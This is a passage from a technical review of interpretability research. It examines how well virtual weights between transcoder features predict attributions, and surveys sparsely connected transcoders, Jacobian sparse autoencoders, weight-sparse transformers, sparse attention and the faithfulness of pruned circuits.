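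Grouping works less well if the members' weights differ. Suppose a group has two members with virtual weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their total activation is 3. The group contributes 2.7 if only the first member is active and 0.3 if only the second is, so no single weight predicts both cases.

How researchers group the features also matters. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand, sometimes because they had similar edges in the attribution graph. Virtual weights between such groups might agree well with attributions partly because the attributions helped define the groups. Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder vectors would avoid this circularity. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, but no automatic method produced all the kinds of groups they needed.

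The size of a group also affects intervention tests. In the acronym example, the group that promotes "D" as the first letter contains six features, while the group that promotes "A" as the second letter contains only one. Inhibiting the "A" group had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers increased the intervention's strength fivefold. They attribute the initially minor effect partly to the number of features and partly to the group acting on the output through other features.

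*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the grouping and defines scaffold influence, the fraction of a graph's total influence that comes from features that also appear in another prompt's graph in the same group. A similar measure that counted a group as shared even when its active members differed would show how much of the variation between prompts is due to splitting.

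### Expected and measured effects of distance and size

Virtual weights could be expected to predict attributions less well at greater layer distances because of the number of attention paths. Errors in the disturbance tests also grew with distance, but this doesn't confirm the expectation, because both versions of the model used the same attention patterns. The growing errors must have come from the transcoder and the fixed normalization.

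Layer distance may also matter less in a CLT than in per-layer transcoders, because a CLT feature's later writes cross fewer attention layers. If the later writes are also larger, as the growth of the residual stream suggests, most of the signal crosses only a few attention layers. A CLT's virtual weights could therefore predict long-distance attributions fairly well, although this might be because the CLT skips some of the model's own steps.

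Position in the model is a separate factor from the distance between two features. Weight-based descriptions did worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and somewhat better in later layers, so agreement may not fall steadily with depth.

Under the random-vector model, accidental overlaps would fill the list of a target's largest virtual weights as the dictionary grows, while agreement among active sources could stay the same. Feature splitting would also make the list worse by adding large weights from related features that are inactive on the prompt. Grouping can combine these related features, but it doesn't remove accidental overlaps. If several related features are active together and divide one contribution unevenly, splitting could also lower agreement among active sources, which the random-vector model doesn't predict.

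The larger dictionaries gave slightly worse predictions in the disturbance tests, perhaps partly because of accidental overlaps. A disturbance can activate previously inactive features, and a larger dictionary has more features that a disturbance could activate by accident. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

A non-exhaustive literature search also found no study that measures how the agreement between virtual weights and attributions varies with layer distance or dictionary size. The results on path lengths, disturbances and the "during" features are only indirect evidence.

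A researcher could measure the effect of layer distance by calculating the rank correlation separately for sources at each distance from the target, using both a CLT and per-layer transcoders for the same model. The effect of dictionary size is harder to isolate because the number of active features often changes with it. Zhuo and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of reconstruction error by keeping 360 features active per token at every dictionary size. The same approach would let a researcher compare agreement among active sources while keeping the number to be ranked fixed.

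## Models trained to rely on few fixed connections

If virtual weights predict attributions poorly mainly because of unused connections, removing those connections through training should make the remaining ones more predictive. Several groups have trained networks with far fewer connections, which partly tests this.

In the earlier worked example, training could remove source S, which has the largest virtual weight but is never active. But the order of P, Q and R on prompt A would still be wrong, because the three sources have different activations.

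### Sparsely connected transcoders

Jacob Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, made the most direct attempt. Drori trained CLTs, together with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, on 200 million tokens for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each virtual weight has a switch $M_{st}$ that training sets to 0 or 1. Leaving out constants and the embeddings, a target's preactivation is

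$$h_t = \sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,a_s$$

Each connection's switch has the same setting on every input, so a connection that is off contributes nothing on any prompt. Training penalizes the number of connections left on. A weight between features that never fire together doesn't help reconstruct anything, so the penalty should remove it. Unlike a filter based on co-activation, this method can keep a negative weight that reliably turns its target off.

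Each training step runs the features twice, once on the original model's activations and once with sparse connections. In the sparse pass, each feature receives only the embeddings and the outputs of earlier features whose connections to it are on. Training reduces the reconstruction error in both passes and includes a term meant to keep the sparse pass faithful to the original model. Training on the sparse pass alone would probably be unstable, because errors in early layers corrupt the input to all later ones.

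Drori took the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model. Connections into the attention features pass through the heads' fixed matrices, but the method doesn't simplify how the heads compute those patterns.

The reconstruction error fell as Drori allowed more connections per feature, then leveled off above the error of ordinary transcoders and autoencoders. The sparse pass has no error nodes to correct its mistakes, so the mistakes build up from layer to layer even with every connection on. Many features also died, meaning they stopped activating. A similar number died in the ordinary dictionaries Drori trained for comparison, which suggests a basic problem with the training setup, but the sparse pass had even more dead features.

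Some of the remaining connections made sense. A feature for biographies, especially the parts about education, had connections from features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections were less convincing. A feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", had a strong connection from a feature for prefixes such as "multi-" and "twin-".

A feature for capitalized words after "of" still had 169 incoming connections, most from features that seem to fire on "of" in different contexts. This is feature splitting, and the penalty can't easily remove such connections because each may be useful in its own context. These connections are fixed, but a researcher would have to run the model to learn which of the 169 source features are active on a prompt.

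Drori doubted that these connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders, but acknowledged not checking. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether removing unused connections helps. The experiment is also only weak evidence against the idea, because so many features were dead.

The method is hard to scale because it needs a switch for every pair of features. Drori suggests using co-activation statistics to choose about 1,000 candidates per feature before training the switches. This would bring back some of the corpus dependence that limits ERA and TWERA.

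### Sparse Jacobians

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, studied connections through an MLP instead of between MLPs. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, with 32 active features in each. On any token, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs can therefore have a connection. Training penalizes the total absolute size of the Jacobian, whose entry for input feature $j$ and output feature $i$ is

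$$J_{ij} = \sum_{n} (e_i \cdot w_n^{\text{out}})\;\phi'(z_n)\;(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot d_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is the input feature's decoder vector, $e_i$ is the output feature's encoder vector, and $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ are the directions that neuron $n$ reads from and writes to. The two inner products are fixed, but the slope $\phi'(z_n)$ of the neuron's nonlinear function depends on the neuron's current input, so the connection can change from prompt to prompt.

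The penalty greatly reduced the number of large connections but made reconstruction slightly worse. Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects something the models learned.

Farnik and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian predicts more than tiny changes by subtracting 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation is 2.5). For 97.7% of feature pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. They kept all the other input features at their values for that token, so the test shows that most of these connections are nearly linear in a given context, but not that they have the same strength in other contexts.

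Their summary statistics come closer to testing this. They recorded each pair's Jacobian values over 10,000 web documents for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The median standard deviation across a pair's values was about 25%, 25% and 38% of the median absolute size, respectively. That would be fairly steady, but the median pair occurred only three, two and six times, too few to estimate its variation reliably.

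Drori notes that this method allows a feature's strongest inputs to differ from token to token. So even if a sparse Jacobian gives a short list of connections for each token, there may be no short list that applies to all tokens.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models at OpenAI instead of replacing parts of existing ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They analyzed the models' own neurons and channels, so they needed no transcoders or error nodes.

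The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with a similar overall loss.

Removing weights doesn't always simplify a model in this way. In image models, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in pruned models contained a larger share of the attention heads and MLP units than the dense model's circuits did.

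Gao and colleagues also counted how many of a circuit's fixed connections the task uses. The four main components for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. The researchers were optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any task-specific data. The circuit for counting nested brackets has six channels with 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be difficult to trace from the weights alone.

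Once researchers understood the bracket circuit, they could predict the model's mistakes on new prompts. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should increase it. Both changes made the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The fixed weights explain much of this behavior because the averaging head attends about equally to every token, so its attention depends almost entirely on the length of the text. Most heads in ordinary language models are more complex.

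### Small circuits that behave differently

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on short stories and confirmed that the weight-sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the complete model, an attention head at the last token attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining components carry almost no signal from any token except the name.

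In another task, the model had to complete prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned the model into circuits using prompts where the two people had opposite genders. The full model was correct on 81% of prompts where they had the same gender, but many of the circuits failed on nearly all of these. They had learned to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. A circuit of about 30 nodes could do a nonsense version of the task, where the correct next word was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

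Pruning removes some inputs and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. This changes the activations, so the same fixed connections can carry different signals. In Drori's experiments, one node was active on male names in the complete model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. A researcher who infers a plausible mechanism from a set of fixed weights could likewise be wrong, because the weights may support a computation that the model doesn't perform.

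Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. Setting the pruned nodes to zero gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, since researchers don't prune them by directly optimizing task performance, but hasn't tested this.

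### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed MLP weights one at a time, which avoided the problem of removing many components at once. They recorded where the model's predictions changed most. An AI model then wrote a short rule, as a Python function, for when each weight matters.

To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only on tokens where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, while restoring the weight on all the other tokens recovers at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of the tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text:

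| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories have the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. Sparsity made it much easier to predict when a weight matters, although the rules still failed for most weights in the sparse models. The percentages may be too low, because the rules mostly check a few neighboring tokens and would miss weights whose importance depends on meaning or wider context.

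A fixed weight can still matter on only some prompts. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers and has nine incoming weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. These weights are the model's own rather than virtual weights between transcoder features, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well virtual weights would predict attributions in a sparser model.

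### Sparse attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues trained the sparse-attention version of GPT-2 mentioned earlier and describe their method in a revised version of their paper, *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Each head multiplies its usual attention from one token to another by a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). The chance that the gate is open depends on the head's query and key for the two tokens. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to a set target.

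GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. In a 64-token text, that is fewer than ten connections per head, or fewer than two per token across all 12 heads in a layer. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44% of its connections, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs (the individual links between two tokens within a head) to account for 90% of an edge's attribution through attention. A closed gate contributes exactly zero, so the calculation can skip it, which cut the time for each graph to several minutes. The researchers did not train CLTs for OLMo because of the cost.

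Sparse attention should also bring attributions closer to virtual weights. If the gates are closed on every attention path between two features at the same token, the attribution equals the source feature's activation times the virtual weight, apart from normalization. Draye and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The prompt also determines which gates open. In the earlier example about the opposite of "large", the heads' keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", so the virtual weights alone would not show that these heads carry the signal.

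### Whether the retrained model computes as the original did

A sparse model may be easier to explain because it no longer works like the original. This problem applies least to the Jacobian method, which leaves the language model unchanged and only affects which features the autoencoders learn. It is more serious for Drori's sparsely connected transcoders, which could reproduce the original activations through different steps. Drori added the ordinary pass partly to prevent this, but that pass doesn't guarantee that the steps match the original model's.

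Sparse-attention training changes the language model itself. On a task that involves copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, nine heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behavior, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues think much of the original attention was redundant. But the training may have taught the model a simpler way to copy, and the two models' similar loss is consistent with both explanations.

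Weight-sparse transformers are trained from scratch, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. Changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some representations, but the experiments cover only two signals.

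In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple formal proofs, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each circuit. Between the dense model and the one with 75% of its weights set to zero, the overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. Overlap was above chance at other levels of sparsity. Repeated extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but chance alone would give 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse model in that test.

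The objection matters most to researchers using a sparse model to explain a dense one. It matters less for testing why virtual weights and attributions disagree, because that comparison takes place within each model. A researcher could calculate the rank agreement and the direct share in GPT-2 before and after sparse-attention training, using each version's CLT. If agreement rose substantially for features at the same token, attention would be a likely cause of the original disagreement, even if the two versions compute their answers differently. The two CLTs would have different features, so the researcher would also need to check that differences in activation strength or reconstruction error didn't explain the change.
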